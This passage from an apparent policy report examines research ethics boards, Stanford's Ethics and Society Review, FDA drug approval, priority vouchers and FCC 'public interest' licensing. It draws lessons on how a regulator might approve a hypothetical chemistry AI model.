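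The single-board rules probably helped this growth, because commercial boards have long reviewed studies with many sites. They were also faster in the small sample GAO asked. Two independent boards said final approval took about three weeks, while two boards inside institutions said about 18 weeks. Four boards are far too few to generalise from, and the gap has more than one explanation. Commercial boards meet more often and can pay their members, while university boards rely on volunteers and sometimes try to improve a study's design as well as check its safety. But several of the experts GAO interviewed worried that a for-profit board might approve a study quickly to please a client.

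In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented a medical device and sent a protocol for it to three independent, commercial boards. One approved it and later closed. The test shows that a board could miss a fabricated application, but it can't show that commercial boards are worse than university boards, because GAO did not send the same protocol to university boards.

As a precaution, five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample excluded business staff, and four of the five institutional boards excluded people whose job was to bring in research money. Some experts told GAO there is little evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

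Federal agencies inspect few boards. The HHS office that oversees the Common Rule aims to make three or four routine inspections a year. The FDA averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021, which would be one visit every 17 years for each of the 2,300 boards if spread evenly. Inspectors check whether a board has followed the rules, but neither agency has assessed whether board review protects participants, partly because there is no validated way to measure this. HHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to look for one. Without such a measure, it is hard for outsiders to tell a board that approves too easily from one that approves good studies efficiently.

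### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020, Stanford University began to review the risks that ordinary boards must leave out. One of its AI institutes agreed to withhold grant money until researchers completed an Ethics and Society Review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), written by the team that created the process, describes its first year.

Applicants write a short statement, often about a page, on the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They also say how researchers in their field should reduce those risks, and how their own design does so. The team added this second part because early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The institute first judges the proposals on scientific merit and forwards only those it wants to fund. At least two professors from different fields read each one, write comments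 and score their concern from one to five. A panel discusses the hardest cases. It clears a project or asks the applicants to reply, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or recommends against funding. The institute makes the final decision.

The review deliberately takes place at the grant stage, when researchers can still change their data, partners or research question. AI conferences also review ethics, but only after the work is finished. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and conditionally accepted several others.

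The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a reply on all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 small proposals, panel members raised a problem that the applicants had not mentioned.

The published cases show both improvements and some leniency. After the panel asked whether AI tutors would replace teachers, the team building them promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team, developing workplace stress sensors, had no clear plan to stop employers from misusing them. The panel accepted that team's promise to explain the privacy features in its papers, though this would do little to restrain employers who don't read them.

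A third team wanted to analyse satellite images and admitted that authoritarian governments might use its models for surveillance. It argued that such governments could already build their own, so the project added little risk. The panel pointed out that this argument assumed those governments would prefer other tools, but cleared the project without asking the team to respond.

Researchers liked the process. Leaders of 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and all were willing to go through it again. About 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. In interviews with 16 researchers, however, only four could name a concrete change. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work, while five saw no effect. Bernstein and colleagues note that they did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few researchers had applied to the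 programme because it included the review. The results show that busy academics will accept a review of this kind, but they are much weaker evidence that it made the research safer.

The team expected two panels to have similar overall levels of concern about the same proposal, but did not test this. Panel members differed on how hard to push, and at least one wanted to veto several projects. The team thought that if the number of proposals grew to 100 or 400, staff or junior researchers would have to filter out low-risk projects first, which might halve the professors' workload.

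A refusal would not have made any project illegal, and the researchers could still have looked for money elsewhere. This makes the review easier to defend on grounds of academic freedom, but it also leaves the panel with no power over a company that has its own funds.

By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in research funding, according to a submission to the National Science Foundation by Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that adopted the review. Bias was a risk in 80% of the institute's projects, and deliberate misuse in 61%. One project, an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, was similar to the chemistry model. An example in the application form helped its designers realise that someone could use it to find poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers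 consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. The reviewers then began to write a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review had identified the right danger early, but no standard was ready for deciding how much protection was enough.

One medical researcher similarly complained that, in the first year, the process had not helped the team judge whether the benefits outweighed the harms. According to the 2024 submission, reviewers tell the funder when they think a project's benefits do not outweigh its risks, but the submission gives no scale or threshold for that judgement. The people who run the review also supplied its figures, which count the risks that reviewers discussed, not the harms that they prevented. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* finds a similar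 gap in earlier research on ethics review at AI conferences, which looked at single review cycles or at ethical practice in general and did not examine whether the reviews changed the research.

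## Drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA approves a new drug only if it finds the drug safe and effective for a stated use. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938 and evidence of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking the applicant for better safety data. Researchers can track drugs after the FDA approves them, so the agency's record provides unusually good evidence on wrongful approval.

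### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Before testing a drug in people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, a description of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first trial. An ethics board must approve the trial, and the company may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. But when the company later applies to sell the drug, it must wait for the FDA's decision, however long that takes.

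In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for early signs that it works. Phase 3 trials usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. About one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market. Most of the others fail while relatively few people are taking them.

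The company usually meets FDA staff before phase 3 to discuss what the trials should measure and how large they should be. Much of the approval decision depends on this discussion. For example, if the FDA accepts blood pressure as the measure of success for a heart drug, it can't easily object later that the company should have counted heart attacks.

The company then files an application containing its trial data, manufacturing details and a draft label. The FDA has 60 days to check that nothing essential is missing. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, notes that the agency does not test drugs itself. Its doctors, statisticians and toxicologists examine the company's studies, often reanalysing the raw data, and its inspectors visit factories and trial sites. For difficult or novel drugs, the FDA may also ask an advisory committee of outside experts to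 discuss the evidence in public and vote. The agency usually follows the vote but doesn't have to.

If the FDA turns an application down, it sends the company a letter listing the problems, and the company can try again with new evidence. If it approves the drug, it also approves the label, which sets out the uses, doses and warnings. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other uses, so the FDA has much tighter control over what a company can claim than over what patients take.

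After approval, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can order further studies, stronger warnings or limits on who may dispense the drug. It can also withdraw approval. These powers matter because a trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000.

### How the FDA judges benefit

The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which has traditionally meant two well-run trials, although one trial with supporting evidence can be enough. The FDA must also decide whether the benefits justify the risks. Its reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what treatments already exist, what the drug adds, what harm it does, and how far doctors can control that harm. They then explain their conclusion in words, usually without scoring the benefits and risks on a common scale. The FDA can approve a cancer drug that causes heart damage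 in some patients, but it would almost certainly reject a hay fever drug with the same side effect.

The test is narrower than a full public interest test. It mainly concerns the patients who will take the drug, and it leaves out the drug's price and where the company makes it. The FDA sometimes considers other people too. In 2019 draft guidance on opioid painkillers, it said it would consider harm to people who misuse the drugs, including people who were never prescribed them. A regulator deciding on the chemistry model would also have to consider harm to people other than the intended users.

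In guidance documents, the FDA tells companies what evidence it expects for many diseases. These documents do not legally bind the agency, but under its own rules, staff should depart from them only with good reason and a supervisor's agreement. Past approvals also put pressure on the FDA, because a company can ask why it must meet a higher standard than a competitor did. Guidance and precedent do not settle trade-offs such as how much heart damage is acceptable in exchange for an extra month of life.

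The best evidence on consistency comes from comparing the FDA with its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Kashoki and colleagues (2020) examined applications that both agencies decided between 2014 and 2016 and found that they agreed on whether to approve the drug in more than 90% of cases. Agreement was much lower among the ethics boards that reviewed the Veterans Affairs study. However, both agencies approve most of the applications they receive, so they would often agree even if they judged independently and rather badly. Their disagreements often arose because they drew different conclusions about whether the drug worked.

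### Fees and deadlines

Until the 1990s, drug companies and patient groups complained mainly that the FDA was slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that help fund reviewers, and in return the FDA commits to target times for its decisions. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

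According to *The EMA as a potential driver of competitiveness of orphan medicines*, the current review targets are six months for priority drugs and ten months for others. For wholly new drugs, the review period starts only after the 60-day check, so the wait from submission is about eight or twelve months. The FDA has recently approved about fifty wholly new drugs a year, and it also decides on many new uses and versions of existing ones. Its staff is shrinking, and Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that 20% of the drug centre's staff left within a year.

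Deadlines may lead to worse decisions. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were much more likely than others to be withdrawn or given the FDA's most serious warning. The FDA said it could not replicate their numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official also objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline.

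Carpenter admitted to missing four or five serious warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages amount to roughly 13 and 11 drugs respectively, so reclassifying a few would noticeably change the gap.

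In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied a longer period with more measures of safety, and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suggest that deadlines cut short the final stage of review, when the FDA settles label warnings and risk management plans.

According to *News Briefs*, the 2008 study found that drugs approved after the deadline did better than those approved just before it. This makes it more likely that the deadlines themselves caused some of the harm, although the evidence is observational and cannot prove this. If the harm arose only because difficult drugs take longer to review and also turn out to be more dangerous, drugs approved after the deadline should have done badly too.

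The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which receives some industry funding, found no link between the 1992 law and the rate at which drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, as Applied Clinical Trials reported. Both findings could be true, since the overall rate might stay the same while more of the safety problems occur among drugs approved in a hurry. Carpenter and his colleagues also accept that deadlines could do more good than harm if patients gain enough from faster decisions. An AI regulator could still apply their finding, perhaps by letting reviewers extend a deadline when safety questions remain open.

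### Drugs approved too late and drugs approved wrongly

The best-known criticism of the FDA is that it causes a "drug lag", in which patients die waiting for drugs already available in other countries. The usual example is beta blockers, which can prevent deaths after a heart attack. Several were on sale in Europe years before they reached the United States. In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, one of them, could save 10,000 American lives a year.

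Practolol turned out to be an awkward example for the critics, because British doctors found that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Other beta blockers were safer and saved lives, so the critics were probably right that delaying the whole class did harm. But at the time, a regulator could not easily have known which beta blockers to approve quickly.

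The criticism now applies less to review times, because experts quoted by Perrone describe FDA reviews as the fastest in the world. It still applies to the years companies spend on the trials the FDA requires. Patients who would have benefited from a drug during those years are hard to identify, whereas patients injured by an approved drug can complain and sue. Officials therefore have a reason to fear wrongly approving a drug more than wrongly refusing one.

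The FDA also wrongly approves some drugs. *News Briefs* lists the painkiller Vioxx, withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the diabetes drug Rezulin, withdrawn in 2000 because of liver damage. Both were approved at the deadline. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of Canadian withdrawals, cites an estimate that 16 of 548 new drugs in the United States, or 2.9%, were eventually withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 4.2% in Canada. A withdrawal rate is only a rough measure of error, because it leaves out useless drugs that stay on the market and includes drugs that were reasonable to approve on the evidence available then.

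Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tried to estimate how strict the FDA should be for different diseases. In a standard trial, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. Lowering that chance keeps out more useless drugs, but also rejects more effective ones unless the trial is larger. They used data on the death and disability each disease causes to estimate the harm from each kind of error, then looked for the approval threshold that would minimise total expected harm.

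For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was about 25%, ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was between 1% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was slightly too lenient. At a 25% threshold, 250 of every 1,000 ineffective drugs would pass, instead of 25. This could still be worthwhile if patients have little to lose and the few drugs that work are very valuable.

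The exact figures depend on the probability, before the trial, that a drug works and on how harmful its side effects are. They also don't account for how companies would respond. The formal models of approval suggest that a lower standard might encourage firms to submit weaker drugs. But the general conclusion is convincing: one evidence standard for every disease will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. The FDA already adjusts its standard in practice. For example, "accelerated approval" lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, while the company keeps testing whether patients live longer or feel better.

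### Aducanumab and the drug industry's influence

In 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. Biogen had stopped two phase 3 trials of the drug in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Its later analysis of further data suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline slightly in one trial but not in the other. Before the approval, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

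The FDA approved the drug anyway because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help them. The FDA had not asked the committee to consider approval on that basis, and three committee members resigned. A congressional investigation later criticised the unusually close collaboration between Biogen and FDA staff, and found at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between them in a year.

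It is hard to say how much of this was capture. Patient groups had also campaigned for the drug, and some FDA officials seem to have believed that it worked. A similar drug, lecanemab, later slowed decline modestly in a large trial, which made the theory about amyloid more plausible. But the FDA changed the basis for approval after its advisers rejected the original one, so outsiders had good reason to doubt that it was applying a fixed standard. In 2022, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to cover aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials. Few patients took it, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

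Industry fees are another possible source of influence. In 2008, they paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News, and they now fund roughly two-thirds of its work on human drugs. A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency does not earn more by approving it. Companies have more influence when the fees are renegotiated every five years, because they can then press for faster reviews and other changes.

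Staff may also hope to work for the companies they regulate. Bien and Prasad (2016) followed FDA reviewers of drugs for cancer and blood diseases and found that 15 of the 26 who had left the agency later worked for or advised the industry. This doesn't show that they had been lenient, because drug companies value people who know what the FDA wants, and a strict reviewer may know that as well as a lenient one. It would be much stronger evidence of leniency if reviewers who later joined industry had made more favourable decisions.

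### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced a programme to review selected drugs in one or two months. Under the programme, a company with a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher gets more contact with reviewers and can submit its evidence in stages. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a company can qualify for a voucher by responding to a public health crisis, developing an innovative breakthrough, meeting a large unmet medical need, moving drug production to the United States or making treatment more affordable.

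The FDA normally leaves social benefits such as production and price out of its decisions. The programme uses them to choose which drugs to review first, without changing the legal standard for approval. In principle, this is a sensible way to bring the wider public interest into a technical approval process, because a drug that helps the economy still has to work. But the selection process gave politicians a new way to influence the agency.

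Perrone reports that White House announcements of price cuts repeatedly came with vouchers for the companies that had agreed to them. FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk in time for a presidential news conference. By June 2026, ten of the 22 vouchers had gone to companies with White House pricing deals, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026), a consumer group that opposes the programme.

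That figure alone proves little, because affordability was one of the official criteria and the companies with pricing deals were often large ones with many drugs. The lack of published reasons is more worrying. CSPI searched the FDA's press releases and podcasts and found no reason for 13 of the 22 choices. The FDA didn't publish a guide to how it selected drugs until January 2026, after it had chosen 18. Without reasons, nobody outside the agency can check whether it treated similar drugs alike. RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reports that even industry groups asked for more transparency.

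Accounts also differ on who made the final decisions. In January, several people told Perrone that a committee of senior officials voted on approval and that the scientists who had reviewed the drug had no vote. Two senior officials had declined to sign approvals because they doubted whether the programme was legal. The FDA's *FAQs* state that the committee makes only a non-binding recommendation and that the relevant FDA centre decides as usual.

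The reviewers kept some independence. Reuters reported in January that they had delayed two drugs over concerns about safety or effectiveness, one of which the FDA linked to a patient's death. The other, a treatment for a rare blood disorder, appears as not approved on CSPI's list, which runs to May. But reviewers also came under pressure to hurry. One person involved told Perrone that staff had to keep the review of Eli Lilly's obesity pill moving even though some data on its chemistry seemed to be missing.

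The programme did speed up some approvals. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than normal. Most still took longer than the target suggests. CSPI calculated that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the FDA announced the voucher, although some of that time may have passed before the company applied. The programme may also have made other companies wait longer. Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, said in Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* that it probably penalised every other application.

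Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. On 12 November, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department says the programme is continuing. McGovern says career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still in it. Congress never created the vouchers, and the FDA set out most of the rules on its website rather than in regulations. This made the programme quick to start, easy to use for political purposes, and easy to stop.

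### Lessons for AI

The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises large AI companies, brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists to discuss what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* summarises the discussion, in which the participants disagreed on some points.

The most important lesson is that a regulator's power to veto products can produce information. Drug companies once revealed little about how their products worked, but they must now run trials and give the FDA the results to win approval. The FDA analyses the data and publishes much of what it learns, sometimes contradicting the company. Doctors and researchers have learned a great deal about drugs in general as a result. An AI regulator with the same power could demand evidence that developers now keep to themselves or never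 collect.

The FDA's power is greatest before a product goes on sale. It has been less successful at forcing changes afterwards, when the company already has customers. AI Now points out that most enforcement against AI companies happens at this later stage. It also warns against copying the way the FDA is funded, because the agency has to account for its budget to the companies that pay its fees, which gives them leverage over it.

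Participants also thought that a regulator should test whether an AI system is useful as well as safe. The AI Now Institute argues that nobody can tell whether benefits outweigh harms without clear evidence of the benefits, which is often missing. For the chemistry model, the company might have to show that chemists find useful drugs faster with it than with existing software. This is harder for a general-purpose model, whose maker may not promise anything specific enough to test. Participants therefore thought that the FDA's approach would work best for particular uses of AI. They also thought that identifying every possible harm from an underlying model might be impossible.

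After the FDA approves a drug, doctors can still refuse to prescribe it and insurers can refuse to pay for it, as Medicare largely did with aducanumab. AI has few equivalent checks. For example, an employer may buy a system to use on job applicants, who often don't know about it and have no way to refuse. AI Now suggests requiring developers to keep detailed records of how they build and test their systems, which would help outside auditors and investigators even if the regulator couldn't block a release.

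## US broadcast licences and the "public interest" standard

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio and television stations under a law that requires it to serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Unlike the FDA, the FCC can consider almost anything, from who owns a station to how well the station covers local news. Its record therefore shows how a regulator applies a public interest test with few limits.

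### How the standard began

A 1912 law made it illegal to broadcast without a federal licence. But court rulings prevented the government from refusing a licence on the grounds that a new station would cause interference, as the Supreme Court later recounted in *FCC v. RCA Communications* (1953). By 1926, stations in some cities were drowning each other out. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which set up a commission to choose among applicants according to the public interest. In 1934 Congress transferred this task to the FCC and kept the same standard.

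Congress borrowed the phrase "public interest" from railway and utility laws, where it had a narrower meaning. A railway commission could ask whether a town needed a second line, but it is much harder to say which of two radio stations a town needs. Brotman (2017), in *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation*, finds that Congress, the courts and the FCC have been unclear about the standard for decades.

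### Choosing between rival applicants

In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled that when two applicants wanted the same frequency, the FCC could not license one without giving the other a hearing. These comparative hearings resembled trials. Lawyers questioned witnesses about each applicant's plans, and an examiner recommended a winner. The commissioners could overrule the examiner, and the loser could appeal to the courts.

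The FCC developed its criteria case by case and set them out in a 1965 policy statement, as Judge J. Skelly Wright explained in a 1971 ruling. Its two aims were to secure good service to the public and to spread control of the media among many owners. The FCC would consider what other media an applicant owned, whether the owners would run the station themselves, their programme plans, past record and character, and how efficiently they would use the frequency, but it gave these factors no fixed weights. If one applicant owned the local newspaper but would manage the station full time, and the other owned no media but lived far away, a lawyer could make a respectable case for either. In 1962, Judge Henry Friendly had already used the FCC's television decisions as a leading example of an agency without clear standards.

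A contest over a Boston television channel shows how long the process could take. In 1957 the FCC chose a company that owned a local newspaper. The newspaper's publisher was later found to have lunched privately with the FCC's chairman while the case was pending. After more hearings and appeals, the FCC gave the channel to a rival group in 1969, and the original station went off the air in 1972. About ten years later, the new owners sold their station for $220 million. Because licences were so valuable and the criteria so vague, applicants had good reason to spend heavily on lawyers and lobbying.

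The criteria also lacked supporting evidence. In 1993 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's preference for owners who would manage their stations themselves, because in 28 years the agency had collected no evidence that such owners ran better stations. The FCC suspended its comparative hearings while it looked for a new basis for its decisions.

Broadcasters who already had a licence usually kept it. According to a 1970s government chronology in the *Briefing Book on Broadcast License Renewal*, the FCC reaffirmed in 1951 that a good past record outweighed a newcomer's advantages on other criteria. This made renewals more predictable, but it meant a newcomer with the better plan could still lose.

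### Coase's alternative

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that the government should sell frequencies instead of choosing who deserved them. He thought that the phrase "public interest, convenience, or necessity" had no definite meaning, and that the FCC's decisions were too inconsistent to give it one.

The usual defence of licensing was that frequencies are scarce. Coase replied that land is scarce too, and people buy and sell it. In his view, stations had interfered with each other in the 1920s because nobody owned the frequencies. If the law defined rights to use them, and owners could trade these cheaply, they would tend to reach whoever could make the most valuable use of them, regardless of who held them first. Prices would also reveal information that officials lacked. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction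 Cost Economics* (2023), Coase asked why a commission should decide whether a frequency went to the police, a taxi service, an oil company or a broadcaster.

Leo Herzel had made a similar proposal in 1951, but neither he nor Ronald Coase persuaded Congress at the time. Communications experts mocked Coase's idea and the industry opposed it, according to *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*.

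Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, reply that Coase overlooked one reason for regulation. Lawmakers in the 1920s worried about interference but also feared that a few owners would gain control of political debate. An auction could make such control more likely, because a company that already owns every other station in town may bid the most for the last one. Bids also reflect what a station is expected to earn from advertisers, which may have little to do with the value of its news.

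This is a good argument against auctions without other rules, but a weaker one for comparative hearings. Congress could limit how many stations one company may own, pay openly for educational stations, and auction the remaining frequencies. It's harder to write a rule for something like fair news coverage, but an official's discretion is also most dangerous there, because a politician may consider coverage fair only when it is favourable.

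Coase's solution would not work for approving the chemistry model. The FCC had to decide who should use a frequency, whereas an AI regulator has to decide whether anyone should release the model. A high bid would show that the company expected large profits, but it would not measure the risk of a mass poisoning. But Coase's complaint about vagueness applies just as much to AI.

### What lotteries and auctions left in place

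Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* describes how Congress slowly moved away from hearings, allowing lotteries in 1981 and auctions in 1993. Lotteries were quicker but attracted speculators. One group won the mobile phone licence for Cape Cod and resold it for $41 million in 1989. Auctions brought that money to the government instead, but Congress at first left out radio and television licences. Hazlett thinks auctions were delayed so long partly because regulators wanted to keep their influence over broadcasters. Congress extended auctions to new commercial stations in 1997.

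In 1996 Congress ended comparative hearings for licence renewals. The FCC must now renew a licence if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations or pattern of abuse. It may consider rival applicants only after refusing the renewal.

The public interest test still applies to station sales, where the FCC now has much of its discretion. The FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025) explains the test. The FCC first checks that the sale is legal, then looks for harms, including harm to competition. If there are none, or if conditions or promises would deal with them, it considers the benefits. The applicants must prove that the benefits are more likely than not, and each benefit must come from the sale, be verifiable and be likely to reach consumers. If the FCC can't find that the sale serves the public interest, it must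 order a hearing. The law forbids it to consider whether a different buyer would be better.

This is much more orderly than the 1965 criteria, but it still leaves a lot to judgement. In the Paramount case, the FCC approved the sale even though it admitted that it could not "precisely quantify" the expected benefits.

### Why the courts accept such a broad power

Under the US Constitution, Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency, but it may let an agency fill in the details of a law if the law provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), broadcasting networks argued that "public interest" was too vague to meet this requirement. The Supreme Court disagreed, finding that the law's purpose and the nature of radio gave the phrase enough meaning. It also rejected the argument that refusing licences to stations because of certain contracts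 with networks violated free speech.

Courts can still overturn particular decisions. In the 1953 *RCA* case, the Supreme Court sent a decision back because the FCC had relied on a supposed national policy of favouring competition instead of judging for itself whether competition would help. This review requires an agency to explain its decision, but it rarely settles which public interests matter most.

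The Supreme Court returned to delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The FCC collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its power to tax, partly because the law did not cap the total collected. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. It said Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, and had done so by specifying whom the fund should help and what kinds of service it should support. SCOTUSblog's *Schools, Health & Libraries Broadband Coalition v. Consumers' Research* notes that the Court also allowed the FCC to take advice from a private company because the advice is not binding. An AI regulator that relied on outside testers would probably have to keep the final decision for itself.

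The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for delegating too much power, both in 1935, according to a *Harvard Law Review* comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A law telling an AI regulator to act in the public interest would therefore probably survive a challenge on that ground. But the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, suggests that the Court now controls agencies in other ways, including the "major questions doctrine", which requires clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political importance. So the law would need to give the regulator explicit power to block a model.

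### Political uses of the standard

Officials used the standard against critics almost from the start. In 1931 the FCC's predecessor refused to renew the licence of a Los Angeles church station whose pastor, Robert Shuler, attacked city officials, judges and Catholics on air, and an appeals court upheld the refusal. In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, President Nixon said on a White House tape that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. Groups that included some of Nixon's allies soon challenged the licences of two of its Florida stations. The *Post* kept both, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, wrote that defending them cost more than a million dollars.

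In July 2025 the FCC approved the sale of Paramount, which owns CBS, to the film company Skydance. Skydance had promised that its programming would reflect a range of political viewpoints, that CBS's reporting would be fair, and that it would have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. It also agreed to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias.

The FCC counted these promises as public benefits. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said they would help CBS regain the public's trust, according to TV Tech's *FCC Approves $8 Billion Skydance-Paramount Merger*. The order also cites a similar safeguard against bias in the FCC's earlier approval of Comcast's purchase of NBC Universal. But when labour unions asked the FCC to require a minimum amount of union-made content, it said the First Amendment and the Communications Act's ban on censorship prevented this. It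 is hard to see why those limits should rule out a demand about who makes programmes but allow the FCC to reward a promise about their political viewpoints. The FCC's best answer is that Skydance volunteered, but that is not very convincing because the company needed the FCC's permission to complete the deal.

The order is also unclear about whether the promises are binding. A footnote says the approval is "not conditional", while the conclusion makes it "subject to the commitments".

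Shortly before the approval, Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to President Trump's library fund to settle his lawsuit over a CBS interview, according to Public Knowledge's *FCC Formally Approves Paramount Global/Skydance Media Merger*. Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, accused the FCC of pressuring Paramount to settle. In its order, the FCC called the lawsuit unrelated. Because the public interest test is so flexible, outsiders can't easily rule out that the payment bought the approval, though the timing doesn't prove it.

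**Nexstar and Tegna.** In March 2026, FCC staff approved a $6.2 billion merger between two owners of local stations, waiving a rule that bars any company's stations from reaching more than 39% of the national audience. *FCC approves the merger of local television owners Nexstar and Tegna* (Folkenflik, 2026) reports that Carr had endorsed the deal right after Trump did. The FCC (2026) argued that the merger, with Nexstar's commitments, would support local news and help stations stand up to the national networks. In *Gomez Condemns Closed-Door Approval of Unlawful Nexstar/TEGNA Merger*, Gomez (2026) objected that the commissioners had not voted on the merger.

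The FCC approved the Nexstar-Tegna deal in 121 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nexstar-TEGNA Deal Sails Through Carr's FCC in a Speedy 121 Days*. Paramount's deal with Skydance had taken 321 days from the FCC's acceptance of the application, even though Skydance owned no stations and needed no waiver of the national limit. A major change to the application caused part of that delay. In 2023, under a different chair, FCC staff had sent an earlier sale of Tegna to a hearing over possible job cuts and higher fees for cable companies, and the buyer gave up. The two Tegna deals had different structures, so their different outcomes are weak evidence of inconsistency. But applicants could reasonably conclude that the outcome depended on who ran the agency.

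**ABC.** In April 2026, shortly after a joke by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel angered Trump, the FCC ordered eight ABC stations to apply early for licence renewal. Their reviews were not due until October 2028 (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*). The FCC said it was investigating discrimination linked to DEI policies at ABC's parent company, Disney, and denied that this was a pretext. Defending the FCC's actions against ABC more broadly, Carr said that broadcasters get free use of valuable airwaves and in exchange "have to operate in the public interest" (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*).

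On 25 November, a federal judge blocked the early review, finding that ABC was likely to prove illegal retaliation. The Associated Press' *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (2026) quotes her as writing, "This is not a close case." She refused to also ban informal threats, because ABC had not said what they might be. The ruling is preliminary, and the FCC plans to appeal. The judge relied on the First Amendment, not on any limit in the public interest standard. The First Amendment may be less useful to an AI company if a regulator delays its model for political reasons unrelated to speech.

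### What a statute would have to specify

For a "public interest" standard to limit a regulator, the law should list which benefits and harms count and which do not. For the chemistry model, the list might include new medicines and mass poisoning, and exclude the company's politics and the president's opinion of its owners. The exclusions should cover promises that applicants volunteer as well as conditions that the regulator imposes. Otherwise, an official can hint at what would help the application and wait for the company to offer it.

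The law should also specify how large and how certain the benefits must be. The FCC treated new investment as a benefit when it approved the Paramount sale. Its staff did so again in September 2026, when they allowed Gulf state funds to hold large non-voting stakes in the company (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds*). Most buyers bring money, so counting investment as a benefit hardly separates good deals from bad ones. A stricter law would require the regulator to publish its estimates of the main benefits and harms and explain why the benefits would not happen without the project.

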